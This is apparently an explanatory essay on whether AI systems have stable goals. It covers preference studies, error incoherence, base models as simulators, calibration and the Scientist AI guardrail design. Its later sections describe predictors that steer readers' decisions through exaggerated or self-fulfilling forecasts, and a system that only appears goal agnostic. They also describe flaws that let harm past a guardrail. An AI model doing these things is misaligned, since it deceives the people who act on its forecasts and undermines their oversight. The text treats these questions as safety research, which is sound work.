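The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the method had created this preference by forcing the model to take a side. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, it favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

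The two findings are compatible. A slight preference could appear only when a model has to choose, and developers may have trained the model to answer sensitive questions neutrally. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not exactly replicate the original analysis. Still, a preference that disappears when the model is allowed not to state it is poor evidence of an end that the model would pursue.

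A model that reports no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. If it is indifferent between saving ten lives in one country and ten in another, it should choose the larger number once one option rises to eleven. If it still reports no preference, it has a preferential gap. A tester can therefore learn more by slightly improving one option than by repeating the question.

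Khan and colleagues found larger effects of wording than the earlier robustness checks had. They gave five models survey questions about social values and changed only the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries' average human answers, which is 0.114. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to give reasons before their ratings changed some of the ratings substantially.

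Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Mazeika's team averaged answers over both orders of the options, which cancels any tendency to favour whichever comes first. A model that always answered "A" would therefore appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Averaging is sensible for finding an underlying ranking, but a company that will ask its system each question only once also needs to know how much the order matters.

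*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' abstract preferences predict their concrete choices. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its ranking of the values in the abstract comparisons had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7, so its firmer preferences did predict its choices.

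But the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. When they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them. Some models declined so often that they left few choices to rank, which weakens this last result as evidence against stable preferences. Still, it suggests that models produce a complete ranking of values partly because they are required to choose.

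### Whether a preferred outcome motivates the system

The utilities fitted to a model's survey answers may not affect anything else it does. To test whether they do, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards for good work.

The researchers first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the original finding of consistent rankings holds for these models too.

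Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. The instructions described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

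When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could notice it. The models did worse work for plainly harmful causes, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached. If the models had not believed in the sponsor, a harmful cause should have made no difference either. Training seems to have given the models an aversion to harmful causes that affects their work, but the fitted rankings of lives and policies did not predict how well they wrote.

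Expected utility also requires more than a ranking, because a chooser must know how much better one outcome is than another to decide whether it is worth a risk. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models estimate such differences consistently when judging on a person's behalf. If a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between the kettle and the toaster plus $15. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. Since the models were estimating someone else's preferences, this bears on how precisely a model can represent a set of values rather than on whether it has its own.

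### Consistent choices that change with mood

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on the four axioms of expected utility theory. Models followed the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. But some tasks stated a clear goal, so a high score partly reflects skill at pursuing a goal the researchers supplied.

The team then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It had to choose between a sure sum S and a chance p of winning G. Its choices switched sharply where pG equals S, so it would nearly always turn down a sure $5 for a 10% chance of $100, though nobody had told it to maximize its expected winnings. It also weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains, as people usually do.

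The model did strongly prefer bets with known odds of 50% to bets with unknown odds. That alone doesn't violate expected utility theory, because the model may estimate that the unknown odds are worse. The preference would violate the theory if it persisted when the model could choose which side of the unknown bet to take.

Next, the researchers tested whether emotion affected the model's choices. It almost never gambled when a prompt told it to act mildly afraid, but gambled more when told to act angry, even where it should expect to lose. The model may simply have been following instructions to play a part, but adding patterns associated with an emotion directly to its internal activations also changed its choices, though less strongly and less reliably.

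These manipulations lowered the model's scores on the axioms only modestly. Its choices in each mood therefore came fairly close to fitting a utility function, but the function changed with the mood. A system at the electricity company could likewise make sensible, consistent decisions about the reserve station for a calm engineer, and different but equally consistent ones for a frightened engineer.

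### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to explain by a single goal. He called this the *hot mess* theory. His evidence was a small survey in which one group of people ranked machines, animals, people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence, but this may reflect how people use the two words more than how the entities behave.

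Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, looked for more direct evidence in the mistakes of AI models. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence for a set of tasks is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

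Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A system with a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009 has an error-incoherence of 0.9. A system whose squared bias and variance are both 0.2 has an error-incoherence of 0.5, although its total error is 400 times as large.

The measure can also make a reliable system look incoherent. Suppose a model's code passes a test with probability p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the variance's share of the total error, which is the error-incoherence, is p. Code that passes nine times out of ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while code that always fails has 0.

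Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being modified. They also gave Qwen3 a broader test of knowledge. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science questions, they collected three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

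Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all of these settings, and with the number of actions in the software repairs. This could be because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but about the same accuracy.

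This control rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. Some questions may have only one or two answers that seem plausible after a short argument, but several that seem plausible after a long one. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused. When the team used a setting that gives models more room to reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that long reasoning may not be the cause.

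Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though those results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

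*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, objects that most of the experiments show error-incoherence staying level or falling as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The essay's author also thinks the ratio reveals little about danger, because a superintelligence that made tiny, random errors would score as highly incoherent, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent. In a reply below the essay, Hägele's team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. Their revised summary uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

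The critic seems right about what the ratio can show. It compares answers with a target that the researchers chose, so it can't detect an end they didn't think of. A burglar who uses a different window every night would show high variance in windows even though his aim never changes. The ratio's rise with longer reasoning is still useful to forecasters, because it suggests that a system's failures on long tasks will differ from one attempt to the next.

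She can reduce that scatter by averaging several answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging four answers lowers the variance to 0.075 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.175, which is mostly systematic error. Averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be undone and retried, such as shutting down a power station.

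The team ran its experiments in the summer of 2025, and newer systems can work through much longer tasks. Whether their errors scatter in the same way is an open question.

### A checklist

The forecaster can use the tests below on her own system. The last two are the most informative, because consistent survey answers alone give no reason to expect a system to reach the same unrequested result by different routes. She should run them in a simulation, with the same tools and style of request that the company will use.

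| Test | Supports a model with stable ends | Supports only local consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for choices without stating a goal, and allow "no preference" | Firm preferences remain, and a slight improvement to one option breaks ties | A ranking appears only when the system has to take a side |
| Change the wording, order, assigned role or mood | One utility function fits the choices in every version | Each version fits a different utility function |
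| Make an outcome depend on the quality of the system's work | It does better work for outcomes that it ranks higher | The ranking predicts survey answers but not the quality of the work |
| Repeat the choices during and after a long task | The choices stay the same, even as delayed rewards come due | The choices agree only within a short session |
| Run the same task many times | Different actions keep leading to the same result, which nobody requested | The failures scatter, and no unrequested result recurs |
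| Block the usual route to that result | The system finds another route | The system stops or repeats the blocked action |

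## Judging a pretrained text predictor

Nearly all the language models in these tests were chat assistants, not the pretrained text predictors, or *base models*, that developers build them from. A base model is closer to a pure predictor than most AI systems in wide use, but it predicts documents rather than the world, and a forecaster has to allow for the difference.

### What next-token training rewards

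A base model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In training it works through real documents, and its penalty at each position is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If q is the model's probability, the penalties for a document of N tokens add up to

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

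If the model gives the tokens of a three-token document probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, it gives the whole document a probability of 0.1, and the total penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the ideal limit of this training has an exact description. Let p be the distribution that the training documents come from. The expected penalty is lowest when, for every context c and every continuation y,

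$$q(y \mid c) = p(y \mid c)$$

If 60% of the documents that open with a certain passage continue with "demand" and 40% with "load", the ideal model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The ideal probabilities don't depend on whether the documents are true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that matching p exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. But training should remove simple kinds of miscalibration long before that. Suppose a model gives some recognizable group of texts, A, a total probability of 0.6, when such texts come up only half the time. We can adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the expected penalty is q(A) − p(A) = 0.1, so a slightly smaller s lowers the penalty. Lowering A's total probability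 to 0.5 reduces the expected penalty by about 0.02. A model flexible enough to learn this adjustment should learn it, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain why base models tend to be calibrated.

### Right about documents and wrong about the world

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) argues that mimicking text is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. Its example is the misconception that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. People often write this, so a good text predictor will often write it too. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark built around such misconceptions, with questions chosen so that ordinary text prediction doesn't favour the correct answer.

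A careless source makes the problem worse. Suppose that careless authors write 20% of all posts about saving electricity. A careless author repeats any given myth with probability 0.8, and a careful author with probability 0.1. The prompt is a post that has already claimed that turning the thermostat to its maximum warms a house faster, and that a television on standby uses no electricity. It is about to discuss whether leaving a lamp on all night uses less electricity than switching it off and on again. The ideal text predictor works out who is probably writing:

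| Myths already in the post | Probability that the author is careless | Probability that the post repeats the next myth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Two | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Nobody who sees only the same text can improve on 0.76 as a forecast of what the post will claim. But when the model writes that leaving the lamp on saves electricity, anyone who knows about lamps can tell that the statement is wrong and in which direction. The model is therefore efficient at predicting the document but not at describing lamps. It may even represent the facts about lamps perfectly, since information about which claims are true helps it distinguish careful authors from careless ones. If a prompt contains mistakes, the model may continue it with another, so a false statement is only weak evidence that a base model lacks the relevant information.

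The same applies to forecasts. If the forecaster at the electricity company gives a base model the opening of a newspaper story that ends with "the chance of record demand tomorrow is", the model should produce the number that such a newspaper would print. Newspapers mostly discuss record demand when they expect it, so on an ordinary day the number will be too high. If she instead gives the model a grid operator's log of hourly meter readings, an accurate prediction of the next entry will also be an accurate prediction of demand, because the entries in such a log are nearly always the true readings.

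Even a model trained only on true documents will write false ones. People who write down someone's birthday usually know it, so the documents state a date without hedging. A model that has no information about the date can spread its probability evenly over 365 days, which is perfectly calibrated. But the text it generates will give a single date, which is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

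Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared several ways of getting a probability out of a model. They showed six base models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, each with one of the possible answers. In one version they asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability the model gave to the word "true". In another they had the model write a percentage. They sorted the results into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of answers that were correct. The average calibration error across the six models was about 0.10 for the probability of "true" and 0.39 for the written percentage. Little of a base model's training involves rating answers, which may explain part of the difference. A written percentage is also predicted text, so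 it need not match the model's own probabilities.

### Characters and the model that predicts them

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 unsigned articles, each a list of ten claims. About a third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of claims, and a third from authors who believed another. The rest came from authors who believed both sets, even where the two contradicted each other.

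Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's claims 89% of the time. Each article could therefore have a consistent point of view even though the network's articles contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold any belief of its own. The network and authors in his experiment were far simpler than real ones, so it shows how a network can keep different authors' views separate, but not how cleanly a large model does so.

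Since 2022, many AI safety researchers have extended this picture from beliefs to goals. They describe a base model as a *simulator* and the characters in its text as *simulacra*. A character can plan, persuade and pursue an aim, but the model would predict a character with the opposite aim just as readily. For example, a base model continuing the record of a chess game has to predict both players' moves. If it had the goal of making White win, it would give Black's best moves too little probability and get a worse score.

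A tester can easily mistake a character's aims for the model's. One test for an aim is to block the usual route to a result and see whether the model finds another. A model writing a story about a smuggler will pass this test if the smuggler finds the bridge closed and looks for a boat. The tester should therefore repeat the test with a border guard as the main character. If the model now produces equally persistent efforts to stop the smuggling, the aim belonged to the character.

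The distinction offers little protection if somebody acts on the text. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a proposal for building controllable AI around text predictors, accepts that an ideal predictor could write instructions as dangerous as those of an agent that meant harm. It argues only that this is less likely by accident, because the prompt would have to call for such instructions.

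### Coherent in a thin sense

The same proposal describes the ideal predictor as having a utility function, but one that covers only how well each output fits its input. One such function is

$$U(c,q) = \sum_y p(y \mid c)\,\ln q(y \mid c)$$

which is highest when the model's probabilities match the text distribution. This has more content than Shah's function, which gives a utility of 1 to whatever a system happens to do, because p is fixed before anyone sees what the model does. But it says nothing about money, fuel or any other state of the world. If a base model writes a story about a trader who keeps paying to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, the trader is incoherent, but the model may be maximizing U perfectly.

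Some researchers call a system *goal agnostic* if nobody can accurately describe it as having preferences about the outside world that hold whatever its input. One argument for expecting base models to be goal agnostic is that their training data is so varied. A model trained to predict a single chess player might be accurately described as preferring that the player win. But if the training data also includes the opponent, players of other games, novels, computer logs and weather records, almost no preference about the world would help predict all of them.

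A second argument is that training penalizes a model for steering. Suppose the next word is "demand" with probability 0.6 and "load" with probability 0.4, and that text containing "demand" is easier to continue. To steer toward easier text, a model might raise its probability for "demand" to 0.9. Its expected penalty on that word would rise from 0.67 to 0.98, and later words would be no easier to predict, because in training the document continues as its author wrote it, whatever the model predicted.

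Training might leave a model with values slightly different from these, and coherence arguments might suggest that the model would then turn them into a coherent goal about the world. Defenders of goal agnosticism reply that a predictor has an easier way to become coherent. Its preferences already depend on its input, so it can resolve a conflict by making them depend on the input more precisely. Adopting one fixed preference about the world would worsen its predictions in many other contexts.

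These arguments have drawn several objections, some of which their defenders accept:

- *Selection from outside.* A predictor that doesn't care about resources will lose them to systems that do. Developers can also put a goal-agnostic model inside a program and keep the versions that get results, and the combination may be an agent even if the model hasn't changed.
- *Forecasts that affect their own outcome.* When a prediction influences what happens, several different outputs may fit equally well, and the score doesn't choose among them. The defenders' ideal predictor has no preference here either, but that is an assumption.
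- *Imitation.* A system might only want to look goal agnostic. Defenders answer that if it behaves this way in every circumstance, the difference doesn't matter. That is fair as a definition, but a tester sees only some circumstances.
- *Carelessness.* A system with no goals also has no reason of its own to check whether a plan it has written would cause an irreversible accident.

The argument from training also seems weaker for rare contexts, because a bias that appears only once in a billion documents adds almost nothing to a model's training loss, while one that distorts every chess game adds a lot. Even so, selection from outside is the more practical worry, since the systems that companies buy have usually had further training.

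### What post-training changes

*Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes examples of good answers and often reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Two charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards.

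Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. They read the probabilities that each model gave to the four possible answers, first for the base version and then for the post-trained version in its usual chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Calibration error, base → chat | Brier score, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
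| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

Every model chose the right answer more often after post-training, but every Brier score got worse. The chat versions are therefore better for people who only want an answer, but worse on average for people who act on the probabilities at many different thresholds. Most of the worsening came from the post-training itself, which raised the calibration error by an average of 0.13, while the chat format added about 0.03. The models were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident on average, depending on how the researchers asked, when the conversation presented an answer as their own than when the user had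 supplied it.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations of language models on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

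The explanation extends the argument about rescaling a group of texts. To correct its confidence in "Paris", a model must adjust its first word, so it has to estimate roughly how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it starts writing. Reasoning step by step breaks this condition, because the model can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. Base models did become miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first. On simpler problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

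The type of post-training may matter too. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one family and found that the base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers. The first two had learned from the logarithmic score. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after instruction tuning regardless of the dataset, so training on examples may also harm calibration. Post-training can also make answers depend more on phrasing. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 (2023) was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base version.

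Part of the cause is probably what developers reward. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise blames optimizing accuracy without measuring calibration. If that is right, the damage is avoidable. The systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench rely on post-trained models, which suggests developers can recover good forecasts after post-training, at least with extra work.

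### The forecasting rule

The forecaster should predict that a base model will continue a document as the people who write such documents would. She can treat its probabilities for familiar kinds of text as close to efficient relative to herself, though perhaps not relative to a larger model. She should trust its statements about the world only as far as she would trust the kind of document it is continuing. She should expect purposeful behaviour when the text requires a purposeful character, and that purpose to change with the character.

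She can check the rule on documents written after the model's training data end, by comparing its probabilities with how the documents actually continue. Several signs suggest that the rule no longer applies:

- *Post-training.* Someone has trained the model on ratings or rewards. Its probabilities then need a fresh calibration test, in the format the company will use.
- *Reasoning before answering.* The share of sampled answers that agree may no longer match the chance that they are right.
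- *A persistent lean.* Across unrelated documents and characters, the model gives too much probability to text that favours the same result. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that any goal beyond the current prediction must show up as a bias of this kind, although a rare one could escape a finite test.
- *Feedback into training.* The model's own text returns in the data for its successor. *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* gives the example of an explanation of a formula that spreads from chats into papers and blogs. The next round of training then reinforces whatever computation produced it, and so favours computations that pull the world's text towards their own output.

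## Judging a predictor used as a tool

A base model continues documents, but most buyers want answers to questions. Long before chat assistants, people hoped to build very capable AI as a tool that only answers queries, so that they could get superhuman advice without creating a superhuman agent.

### Proposals for AI that only informs

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed Yudkowsky's research organization for the charity evaluator GiveWell and criticized it for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. On his account, both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore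 it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, because it contains no instruction to bring about a result. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why.

Karnofsky contrasted tools with *oracles* as other writers imagined them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. According to him, they assumed that it would be an agent with a drive of its own and that people would have to confine it.

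Yudkowsky replied that year, describing Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself. The description is fair, since a tool that recommends actions must still search through plans and rank them. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader doubted that the mathematics of a safe tool would be much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. Another pointed out that people understand driving directions, but might carry out every step of a long and complicated plan without understanding its purpose, and so without having really chosen the result.

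In his 2019 services model, Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each built for a limited task, including some that help develop new services. The collection could be extremely capable without any single system having goals that cover everything.

Karnofsky's argument applies where programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result. A neural network that writes its answer directly doesn't separate ranking the options from reporting them. If training rewarded its answers for what readers did afterwards, answering is already a way of acting, even though the network only displays text.

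### Adding one line of code

Suppose the electricity company's system estimates the chance of a shortage tonight under three possible actions, and a shortage would cost $100,000.

| Action | Cost of the action | Chance of a shortage | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0.30 | $30,000 |
| Pay large customers to use less | $8,000 | 0.10 | $18,000 |
| Start the reserve station | $20,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

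If an engineer reads the table and decides, the system is a tool. A programmer could instead add one line:

`execute(min(actions, key=expected_cost))`

The company now pays its customers to use less, though nobody decided that it should. The predictor hasn't changed, and it would get the same result as before on every test of its forecasts. But the combined system now maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to minus the total cost. If the programmer raises the cost of a shortage to $200,000, the same forecasts lead the system to start the station. If she types `max` instead of `min`, the system does nothing, which is the most expensive option.

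A system can therefore be an expected-utility maximizer even if the predictor inside it is not. The combined system maximizes only over the three listed actions, one night at a time, so its behaviour is easy to foresee. It would be much harder to foresee if another model wrote the list. Unlike the line of code, the engineer could also consider facts that the score omits, such as that one of the large customers is a hospital.

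The predictor also has to estimate the effect of each action. Suppose staff have always started the station on dangerous nights. It ran on 100 nights, 10 of which had shortages, and stayed off on 900 mild nights, 9 of which had shortages. A predictor that learns only how often shortages accompany each action will give a shortage probability of 0.10 with the station running and 0.01 with it off. Both numbers are accurate, but code that picked the action with the lower number would never start the station. The code needs the probability that a shortage would occur on a given night if somebody started the station.

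### The Scientist AI proposal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest current case for a predictor without goals. It develops the Scientist AI design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed in 2025. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead want to train a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

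The central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the Montreal research organization where several of the team work, gives an example in which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, so the design changes the training data. Software first marks every record as a fact or a claim. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. The Predictor treats whether the source was right as a hidden variable and estimates its probability.

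Suppose a station manager writes that a turbine is sound. The prior probability that the turbine is sound is 0.9, and the manager would write this with probability 0.95 if it was sound and 0.6 if it wasn't. An ideal text predictor would give the manager's sentence a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915. The Predictor instead has to estimate the probability that the turbine is sound given that the manager wrote the sentence, which is 0.855/0.915, or about 0.93. If a sensor then records heavy vibration, which occurs with probability 0.05 in sound turbines and 0.8 in faulty ones, this estimate should fall to about 0.47.

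In general, the ideal answers come from conditionalizing on the whole dataset Dₙ:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question, and P₀ is a broad starting distribution over causal models of the world, weighted towards simple ones. The training penalty is zero only if the Predictor's answers match Pₙ on every question. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so the Predictor would approximate it, sometimes with help from a second component that suggests relevant intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. Bengio and colleagues call Pₙ honest because it depends only on the starting distribution and the evidence, but it can still be wrong if either is poor.

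### Consequence-invariant training

Training is *consequence-invariant* if the effects of deployed predictions never influence which predictor the developers end up with. This means that neither the training penalty nor the choice among saved versions can depend on the actual or expected effects of those predictions.

The electricity company could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose its operators start the reserve station only when the forecast chance of record demand is above 0.5, although the costs justify starting it above 0.2. On a night when the true chance is 0.3, operators with an accurate forecast leave the station off, at an expected cost of $30,000. If a different version of the system reports 0.6, they start the station, which costs $20,000. The exaggerated forecast has a worse expected Brier penalty (0.30 against 0.21), but a manager who keeps whichever version leads to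 lower costs will keep the one that exaggerates. If managers repeat such choices often enough, they will end up with a system whose forecasts steer the decisions of the people who read them.

The rule doesn't prevent the Predictor from forecasting consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also add the observed consequences to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

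Accuracy alone doesn't stop a predictor from steering outcomes when its forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step. It moves up with whatever probability the predictor announces, provided this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in that range is accurate. The predictor could therefore push the number towards 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever it was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

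The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Nothing in the example distinguishes up from down, so a predictor that outputs probability q for an upward move at position z must output 1 − q at position −z. Pushing upwards from both 5 and −5 breaks this condition, but pushing towards 0 from both sides satisfies it, so the condition doesn't rule out steering towards a target that is symmetric around 0. The design requires the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor along the way, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

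When several forecasts would each come true if announced, choosing one amounts to choosing an outcome. The code surrounding the predictor, or scaffold, makes this choice using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

### The guardrail

The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer at all. It asks the Predictor for the probability of some harm that the designers have specified, first if the system releases the answer (p₁) and then if it doesn't (p₀). It withholds the answer if

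$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives them a 55% chance of working but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

This rule measures relative changes in risk. Apart from a floor on very small probabilities, it treats an increase from one in a million to ten in a million the same as an increase from 1% to about 9%. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true for an operator who needs a warning on the coldest night of the year. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

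### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Even if training rewards only accuracy, it might still produce a predictor that understates harms in a pattern that lets some disaster through the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, judged by the ideal probabilities Pₙ. They prove that

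$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

We can sort all the predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands by training penalty. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies.

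The proof is simple algebra, so the conclusion depends on whether R and C are small. The paper argues that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

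This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network that fails to recognize slow manipulation in one conversation will probably fail in the others for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that flaw, R would be at least about 0.01. According to the paper's appendix, the argument for rarity can fail if the harmful mistakes lie in directions that barely affect the training penalty.

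R is also nearly impossible to measure. It includes randomly initialized networks that happen to predict as well as trained ones, and nobody is likely ever to find one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

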